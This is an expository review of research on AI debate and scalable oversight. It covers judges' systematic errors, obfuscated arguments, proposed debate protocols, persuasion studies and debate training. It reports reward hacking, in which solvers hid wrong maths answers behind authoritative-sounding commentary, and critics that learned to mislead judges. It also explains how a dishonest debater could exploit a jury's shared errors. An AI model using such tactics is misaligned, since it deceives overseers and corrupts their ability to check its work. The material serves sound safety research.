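AI safety researchers worry most about errors that judges share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have identified these errors as a weak point of debate. The institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists possible causes, including people's prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

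In another 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata propose juries as a partial remedy for what they call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue on theoretical grounds that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve any error that most members share, and that a larger jury will not help. The results from the uniform AI panels agree with both predictions.

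How much diversity a jury needs depends on who chooses the claims. In the experiments described here, the researchers chose the claims and assigned the sides, and a jury whose members rarely share an error would do well on such a set. But a debater that can choose what to argue can look for the few claims on which most of the jury is wrong in the same way. A jury that is right on 95% of claims offers no protection if the debater can find the other 5%, so average accuracy is a poor measure of a jury's safety against such a debater. A better test would let the debater search for the jury's shared mistakes and would count how many it finds. Carro and colleagues note that their own results cover average cases and do not test this harder one.

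## Claims the judge cannot check

A debater looking for a claim that most of a jury will get wrong can start with claims that no juror can check. In the story experiments, software verified the quotations, so judges could at least rely on those. Most of what experts say in a briefing has no such check, so judges have to test it themselves or take the expert's word.

Testing a claim means running a check that a false claim has a real chance of failing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organiser whose AI system has written a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random from a complete list, such as the requirement that Lee's two sessions do not overlap, and compares the two entries with the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, the check has at least a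 1% chance of finding a conflict, whatever the AI system says. The organiser could also ask the system to explain how it built the schedule. The explanation might suggest where to look, but it could sound just as good if the schedule had a conflict, so it doesn't count as evidence.

A judge who takes an expert's word relies on cues such as the expert's record, manner or credentials. In court experiments, jurors sometimes relied on credentials when they could not follow the science. This can be sensible, but the accuracy of the verdict then depends on how reliable the expert is.

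The more claims a briefing contains, the smaller the share a judge has time to check. A judge who has ten minutes and needs two for each check can test every claim in a briefing of five, but only a fifth of the claims in a briefing of 25. An AI system can add more claims with almost no extra work. A single difficult claim may also take more time to check than the judge has, or require training the judge lacks.

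### Persuasion by volume

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. They instructed the models to argue for one side of a political issue, and the experiments covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence.

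Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Conversations moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word written message from the same model. This fits the evidence from citizen forums that people respond more to live experts than to reading material.

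Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open models: always sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
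| Most persuasive combination of settings instead of the average one | +6.5 | −13.7 |

In the most persuasive combination, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of these were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A participant would therefore have seen six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the inaccurate claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell slightly further, but it did not become more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of good ones.

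A false claim may have moved people about as well as a true one, as one would expect if they were taking the model's word for it. They had little time to check. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims when told to use facts, which leaves about 20 seconds for each.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, so the apparent effect of making more claims could come from something else, such as longer or more confident replies. An AI system with web search did most of the fact-checking, although its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The political questions had no answer key, so the experiments cannot show whether people ended up with worse opinions.

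No opponent took part in these conversations either. Even an opponent with time to check only three claims, picked at random, might have done well, because at an error rate of 30% at least one of the three would be inaccurate about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). Spot checks are a good defence against an expert who is wrong that often, but a much weaker one against an expert who is wrong only once, on the point that decides the question.

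### A critic who says where to look

A judge who cannot check everything could use a critic to find the claims worth checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge received the defence of the solution but no response from the critic.

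The table shows gains on a 0-to-100 score that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Expert and judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
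| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony without testing it. The researchers hypothesise that debate helps only when both conditions hold. Five pairings is a small sample, and because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain in the first row also fell to 7.3 points when the judge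 had simpler instructions.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. With a critic, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A critic can name an input that makes a computer program fail, and the judge can trace what happens. On the programming problems, a second independent advocate did not help judges as much as the critic did.

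The successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so a judge who copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Checking should help more when the critic may be lying, but these critics were free to say what they thought.

### When a little checking hurts

A small experiment from 2026 suggests that judges can also check the wrong things. AI models debated 106 questions about three invented continents, using a page-long description that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another model, which had the description, a limited number of yes-or-no questions about whether the text supported a particular claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

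| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

The larger judge did best with no questions or with twenty, but the twenty-question figure comes from only 39 debates, while the others come from 318 each. Some of the smaller judge's increases could be due to chance.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from misleading answers about true statements. In one debate, it asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the party had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the checking model answered no, and the judge held the answer against the honest debater. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from asking about true but irrelevant statements by the dishonest debater. The checking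 model answered yes, and the judge counted this in that debater's favor. An irrelevant true statement passes the check whichever side is right, so the answer should not have affected the judge's decision.

This was one person's experiment with fairly weak models, and a better checking model would have prevented many of the larger judge's errors. It seems easier to imagine people making the smaller judge's error. Fact-checking a few of a witness's statements, as the organisers of the Dutch climate assembly did, could lead members into the same error if the checked statements had little bearing on the question.

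### Letting the experts settle it

Another way to spare the judge is to ask the experts to resolve their disagreement first. In a procedure that Yuyang Jiang and colleagues tested in 2026, two AI experts with different answers look for the source of their disagreement and examine each other's evidence. Either may adopt the other's answer. After at most five turns, the judge reads the exchange and decides. The test used 620 difficult questions that one expert had answered correctly and the other had not.

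The experts agreed at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judges' 62.1% accuracy therefore mostly measures how often the experts agreed on the right answer. Before any discussion, the better expert in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average.

The researchers also varied the judge for one pair of experts. The procedure beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups, perhaps because those judges could learn something from the argument. The procedure seems to help judges who could not have evaluated the dispute anyway, because they no longer have to try. This is safe only if the experts are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. When both experts settle on a wrong answer, the judge sees two authorities agree, much as the Irish assembly did on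 the sale of state assets.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The original debate proposal relies on an opponent who can point to the error. In the prime-counting example, Bob can do this only if he can count the primes in each half of the range himself. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw the honest debater has no practical way to find. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

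Their small example concerns RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. In a slightly simplified version, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice, who is dishonest, says the number is prime. Bob says it is not.
2. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Alice therefore picks a number X and makes two claims: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none from X up to the square root.
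3. If both claims were true, Alice would be right. Bob knows that one of them is false, but to say which he would need to know roughly where the factor lies. He has to guess.
4. Alice divides the range that Bob has challenged into two and makes the same pair of claims about its halves. Bob guesses again.

After ten rounds, Alice has in effect divided the original range into 1,024 parts. Only one part contains the factor, and neither she nor Bob knows which. If each of Bob's guesses is a coin toss, his chance of having reached that part is 1 in 1,024. If he has missed it, the judge checks a true claim and Alice wins.

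Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat a real debate, since Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is hard and that his own proof is easy to check. But in debates between people about physics, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, and saw no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. To construct one, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues for that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

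Judges cannot protect themselves by rejecting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each had already reached about 30 steps. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 steps, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 74%. At 96% per step, it is 29%. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who says it is probably sound, and an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere.

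An expert witness can also be in Bob's position. She may be sure that a rival's 300-page cost model gives the wrong answer but unable to say which assumption is responsible. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws.

### Rules that penalise fragile arguments

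The judge would have very little to read if the opponent could always find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation with about a million steps, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge needs 20 bits (zeros or ones) to read which step Bob named, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and three more to check that step's result against its two inputs. They prove that for any problem debate can solve efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. But their debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the flaw and obfuscated arguments cannot arise.

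Other theorists have looked for rules that work when the debaters' computing power is limited. *Doubly-efficient debate*, an earlier proposal by members of the same group, guarantees that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But it requires debaters to write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. For a piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

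The 2025 paper introduces *prover–estimator debate*, which still follows a single line of argument but changes the opponent's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. Alice must then choose one and say whether his figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a 50% chance. Alice is now at a disadvantage because she doesn't know where the factor is and so cannot say in which direction he is wrong.

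The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. Some correct arguments are unstable and will lose. The paper accepts this because the rules provide no way to tell correct unstable arguments from false ones. The first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

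*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems, with an example that shows the role of stability more clearly. Alice defends a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 correct papers on it agree. She says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't support it, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of these with a single random pick. Eleven random picks would catch her about 95% of the time.

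Suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single wrong paper would overturn her argument, but checking one of the 50 at random would find it only 2% of the time. Under the new rules, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers are sound.

If each paper's soundness depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim in one run falls to about 1/4³, or 1 in 64. The bottom level then contains nearly a million claims, but around 190 runs would catch Alice 95% of the time. Honesty is each debater's best strategy here on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas prover–estimator debate guarantees this only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they use the human only as a source of answers, so further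 progress would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their answers.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their main result, a single expert proves to the judge that a long computation involving many human judgements gave a particular answer, and the judge checks a few of those judgements. This works if changing a small fraction of the judgements would not change the answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a related method on images, where the answer is a majority vote over many partial views and so tolerates some errors.

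### A judge who makes mistakes

Almost all of these proofs treat the human as an *oracle*, a source of answers that are correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has a person do the checking and allows for mistakes. In the schedule example, let *c* be the chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly, and *q* the chance that a bad schedule passes a check carried out correctly. The chance that it passes a check by this organiser is then at most

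1 − c(1 − q).

With 100 requirements, *q* is at most 0.99. If *c* is 0.9, the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. To reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks in a row. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a single conflict about 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them. If any bad schedule were certain to break at least 20 requirements, 16 passed checks would be enough.

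Extra checks also give a good schedule more chances to be wrongly rejected. The paper's guarantee that a true claim will be accepted weakens with every round, so no number of checks may protect against both errors. Splitting a hard check into easier ones can help, but only if the smaller checks are easy enough to make up for their number.

The paper tested AI models, not people. In its simulations, one model questioned another about its answer without following the formal checking rule. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15% of the incorrect ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the incorrect ones. Haiku could still ask questions about the harder material, but the answers it accepted were no longer more likely to be right.

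### What the proofs assume about the human

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs from the experts | What it assumes about the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with few bits read | The judge can decide after reading very little | Unlimited computing power | Reads and checks without error |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater with limited computing power can win | The complete argument in writing | Answers are correct by definition |
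| Prover–estimator debate | A dishonest prover loses on average | A stable argument, if the prover is honest | Answers are correct by definition |
| Li and colleagues' debate | Honesty is the best strategy on every question | An argument that a few errors cannot overturn | Answers are correct by definition |
| Spot checks of a single expert | The judge can catch a false result with few human answers | A result that a few wrong answers cannot change | Answers are correct by definition |
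| Review by repeated checks | A limit on the chance of accepting a false claim | Adequate answers, if true claims are to pass | Makes mistakes at no more than a known rate |

Requiring that a few wrong answers not matter gives some protection against human error, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding more protection by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with juries that share a briefing, these methods do not remove mistakes that most people make. If people consistently misjudge a certain type of question, far more than a small fraction of the answers may be wrong.

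Buhl and colleagues therefore treat the human's reliability as a separate problem. Their 2025 paper sketches a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The company would train the agent to be honest through debate. The case requires debate rules that prevent obfuscated arguments, and evidence that the agent is not avoiding strategies that would have earned it high rewards in training. It also requires "good human input", meaning that people reliably reward correct answers to the questions that reach them. Better debate rules could prevent obfuscated arguments without making people's judgments reliable.

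The authors do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. To reduce systematic human error, they limit the agent to technical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. That restriction would rule out much of what governments ask citizens' juries to decide.

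## Debaters trained to win over the judge

Under the 2018 proposal, the judge's verdicts train the debaters. Whatever wins approval becomes more common in later arguments, whether it is a sound proof or a way of writing that the judge mistakes for one. Even a judge who is usually right can teach an AI system to be wrong, because the debaters learn which arguments fool the judge.

Suppose an AI system answers 60% of questions correctly. Its judge approves 80% of right answers and 30% of ordinary wrong ones. But one answer in a thousand is wrong in a way that the judge approves 95% of the time. In each round of training, every type of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the judge approves it.

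| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |
| 40 | 38% | 89% |
| 60 | 2% | 95% |

For ten rounds, training works very well because the ordinary wrong answers die out. Then the rare type of wrong answer takes over. Approval rises throughout, so a developer without an answer key would see only steady progress. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a system learns to exploit errors in how it is rewarded instead of doing the task.

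Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding an opponent for exposing such answers. But the opponent is also trained to win over the same judge, so it may learn to mislead the judge too.

### A guessing game about images

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate without any language. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, which was hidden from the judge, a small neural network. One debater named the true digit and the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total. They could choose which pixels to show but not falsify them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

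The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels, from which it identified the digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. In debates, the honest side won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six. This comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but only two in a debate. When the judge could choose any digit in the debate too, and every wrong choice counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won 59.7% of the time with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

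In many of the successful lies, the liar passed another digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because their rules did not let debaters reveal black pixels. If a liar called a 5 an 8, the honest debater could not show the blank space where an 8 would have a line.

This experiment had no single adviser, so it could not show how much the opponent contributed. A more thorough version from 2026 added one. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. Besides digits, it used pictures of clothing and pictures of animals and vehicles. It also used a version of each collection with the simplest statistical differences between classes removed. The adviser and the debaters searched the possible selections by computer and played perfectly against the judge, as if they were already fully trained.

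On the original digits, the judge was right 60.6% of the time with four random cells and 99.2% of the time with the best possible four. Four cells are therefore enough if they are chosen to help the judge answer correctly. The adviser instead named a class and showed the cells that made the judge most confident in it.

The designers could weaken the adviser by making it pick at random from a longer list of its best selections. The weakest version picked from all 58,905 possible selections, so its cells were random. The table shows how often the adviser (or, in a debate, the first debater) named the true class. The designers cared most about this figure because people would use the adviser's answer without the judge once training was over.

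| Images | Adviser with random cells | Strongest adviser | Strongest debaters, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The adviser with random cells does surprisingly well because it names the class that the judge would favour on average over all possible selections. Averaging largely cancels out the judge's errors on single selections, as a vote does with independent jurors' errors.

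A stronger adviser did worse on every set of images. Suppose that one selection in a thousand makes the judge confident of a wrong class. About 59 of the 58,905 possible selections would then do so. A random pick will rarely be one of them, but an adviser that examines every selection will find the most misleading one. Debate probably held up because an opponent who controls half the cells can usually keep such a selection from misleading the judge.

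But debate was barely better than showing the judge random cells. With each method at its best strength, debate was ahead by at most 2.9 percentage points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The opponent seems to have stopped the adviser from exploiting the judge but done little else to help the judge. This may not carry over to written evidence, because four random cells of a digit are informative, while four random lines from a report would seldom settle anything.

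### Judges trained to expect chosen evidence

The judge in these games had learned from random cells and treated the chosen cells as if they were random too. The naive judge in the earlier example of the ten studies made the same mistake.

A judge who knows that an adviser searched for the evidence should give the most weight to evidence that the search would have been very unlikely to turn up if the claim were false. Suppose a pattern of cells appears in 30% of random selections from a real 8 and in 1% of those from a 3. Seen in a single random selection, it favours the 8 by 30 to 1. But an adviser who can try 500 selections will find it in practically every 8 and in more than 99% of 3s, so it barely favours the 8 when the adviser presents it. Suppose another pattern appears in only 5% of selections from an 8 and in one in 100,000 from a 3. The same adviser will find this one in practically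 every 8 but in only about 0.5% of 3s, so it still favours the 8 by about 200 to 1.

In the 2026 game, judges could learn this by training on the cells that advisers or debaters actually chose, with the true class as the answer. As the judge improved, the adviser adapted its selections. When judges could also see the adviser's claim, debate no longer had a clear advantage over a single adviser. These judges were right 94.4% of the time on the original digits with a single adviser and 94.1% with the best form of debate. On the altered clothing, the figures were 75.5% and 76.1%.

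Training helped the judge of a single adviser a great deal. Accuracy on the altered clothing was 75.5%, compared with 50.6% when the strongest adviser faced the untrained judge. Some of the improvement may have come from a weaker search, because the advisers facing the trained judge tried 1,296 selections per image instead of all of them. But 75.5% is also higher than the 72.5% from random cells, which suggests that the judge had learned to use chosen evidence.

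Judges who could not see the adviser's claim did better when they knew who had revealed each cell. In one form of debate, they were right 92.3% of the time with this information and 87.0% without it when there were two turns, and 85.2% with it and 73.7% without it when there were four. The advantage nearly vanished when judges could see the claim, so knowing who revealed each cell may have mainly helped them guess it.

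Judges who saw the claim ended up mostly believing it, but they had learned to doubt it when the cells showed it was false. The adviser's best move was therefore usually to name the true class, whereas it could have named any class to a judge who believed everything.

Researchers disagree about whether to train the judge at all. Irving and colleagues kept theirs fixed because training it during the game requires the true answers, which debate is meant to do without. The designers of the 2026 game recommend training, since otherwise debate may look good only because the judge is naive. One compromise is to train the judge on questions with known answers and then freeze it for the rest, but it may still be naive about tricks that work only on the new questions.

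### Early training with language models

Ansh Radhakrishnan at the AI company Anthropic proposed that compromise in 2023, after training debaters and a judge together. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes the experiment, which used questions about stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The debaters learned from the judge's verdicts, while the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without any arguments stayed at 67%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the gain probably came mostly from improvements in the judge.

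Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success training debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, initially sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They first trained the judge on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, then froze it and trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

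The researchers also measured how much each part of debate helped the judge. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. When they averaged its separate verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, accuracy rose to 72%. It reached 75% when the judge read both cases together, and 77% in a debate, where each side could respond to the other. Most of the 9-point gain therefore came from hearing two cases, which fits other evidence that rebuttals between AI debaters add little.

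Over the course of training, debaters came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters who did well with the judge used in training also did well with a judge that wasn't (a correlation of 0.98). The link was much weaker for consultants (0.51), who had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

A second judge may not always catch such tricks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on the verdicts of AI judges that reason before deciding. These models learned to give misleading answers that also scored well with other judges, including GPT-4.1. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a related failure in models that train on their own verdicts.

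### Debate training in 2026

These early experiments assigned each debater an answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics and let it choose its own answers. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts replace human ratings.

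One copy of the model wrote a solution, and another copy criticised it. A weaker Gemini model, which was kept fixed, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes were favourable, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The problems had known answers, but the researchers used those answers only for measurement. In the comparison condition, the judge read the solution without criticism.

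Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising during training while accuracy peaked and then fell, much as in the example at the start of this section. The solver had learned to surround wrong answers with authoritative-sounding commentary unrelated to the mathematics. One such trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

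With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly and then stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The 2-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more, because a method that has to be stopped at its peak is of little use when there is no answer key to show when accuracy has peaked.

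The experiments also suggest why tricks spread so easily. Learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have much the same weakness on every problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, training on a few questions where a trick works could be enough for debaters to use it on all the others.

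### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers got good results only after limiting criticisms to 50–150 words. Without some such restriction, they think, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

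Even with the limit, the critic mixed real objections with quibbles and emphatic language. The researchers tried instructing it to confirm correct solutions, and also tried instructing it to argue against every solution. Training produced the same combative critic both times, because only the reward shaped its final behavior.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the truth. They accept a dishonest critic because people will only ever use the solver's first answer. The critic exists to make training harder for the solver, and the developers can discard it afterwards. This departs a long way from the hope that training would push both debaters towards honesty. Someone who reads one of these debates to reach a verdict should therefore not expect the critic to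 be truthful.

Wells and colleagues (2026) found that a solver can improve even while the critic misleads the judge. They trained models on competition mathematics with a much weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than it did with training on the correct answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

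The two results are compatible, because a solver learns from the difference between its rewards. Suppose the critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 25% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The solver loses most of its debates, but it still wins two and a half times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the solver's rewards would all be the same and it could not learn from them.

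These results are preliminary because they rest on a single run of each method, and the researchers had put more work into the instructions for debate than for the comparison method. With a stronger judge, the methods performed about equally well. Kenton and colleagues add that the problems were too easy, since the model could solve nearly all of them before training unless its reasoning was kept short.

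It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating many solutions to programming problems and keeping those that most impressed the judge. This made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed the problem, and also selecting critics for persuasiveness made little further difference. But in the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic was no better than none. Training may teach a debater tricks that never appear in a limited set of pre-generated solutions, in which case the critic would have to keep learning to keep up.

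Rebuttals did help in one case. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and allowing it fewer than 50 words. False criticisms then swayed it easily, but letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage. Replies did not help the stronger judge.

In the most worrying result, a critic was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. It learned only slowly to convince the judge, even though a separate test showed that it had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Debate depends on judges recognising a good refutation, but here identifying correct solutions was apparently easier than getting the judge to accept them. Kenton and colleagues do not know whether the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

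All this work was in mathematics, where a critic can point to a faulty step. Citizens' juries usually consider questions of value, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on such questions.

### How human briefers learn

Human briefers also learn what persuades, but they get far less practice than AI debaters. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in each training step, or about 51,000 in a 100-step run, which cost roughly $250. A witness in the Scottish wind-farm project spoke at three juries at most and never saw which arguments the jurors took up.

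The AI debater also faces the same judge every time, so it can learn that judge's quirks. A witness meets a new jury and can exploit only weaknesses that many people share, though such weaknesses do seem to exist. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges explained their verdicts on 196 debates in which one side used an argument designed to exploit a bias. They had sided with that debater 62% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if the biased arguments had made no difference and the sides were otherwise equally convincing. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the samples were small.

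Selection can have some of the same effect as training. A company will probably send its best presenter to a citizens' jury, and organisers may invite back the speakers whom jurors liked. Over the years this favours persuasive witnesses, even if nobody intends to mislead. This pressure is much weaker than a reward after every debate, and it competes with other motives, such as a scientist's concern about facing colleagues who would recognise a bad argument.

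Jurors get even less practice than witnesses do, whereas the judges in the 2026 image game trained on thousands of labelled pictures.

A human briefer could get more practice by rehearsing on AI models that play jurors. GPT-4o's imitations of the participants in the COVID-19 experiment would have been poor practice for persuading a particular juror. But swaying a whole jury takes only a rough idea of what most people find convincing, and newer models may well provide that.
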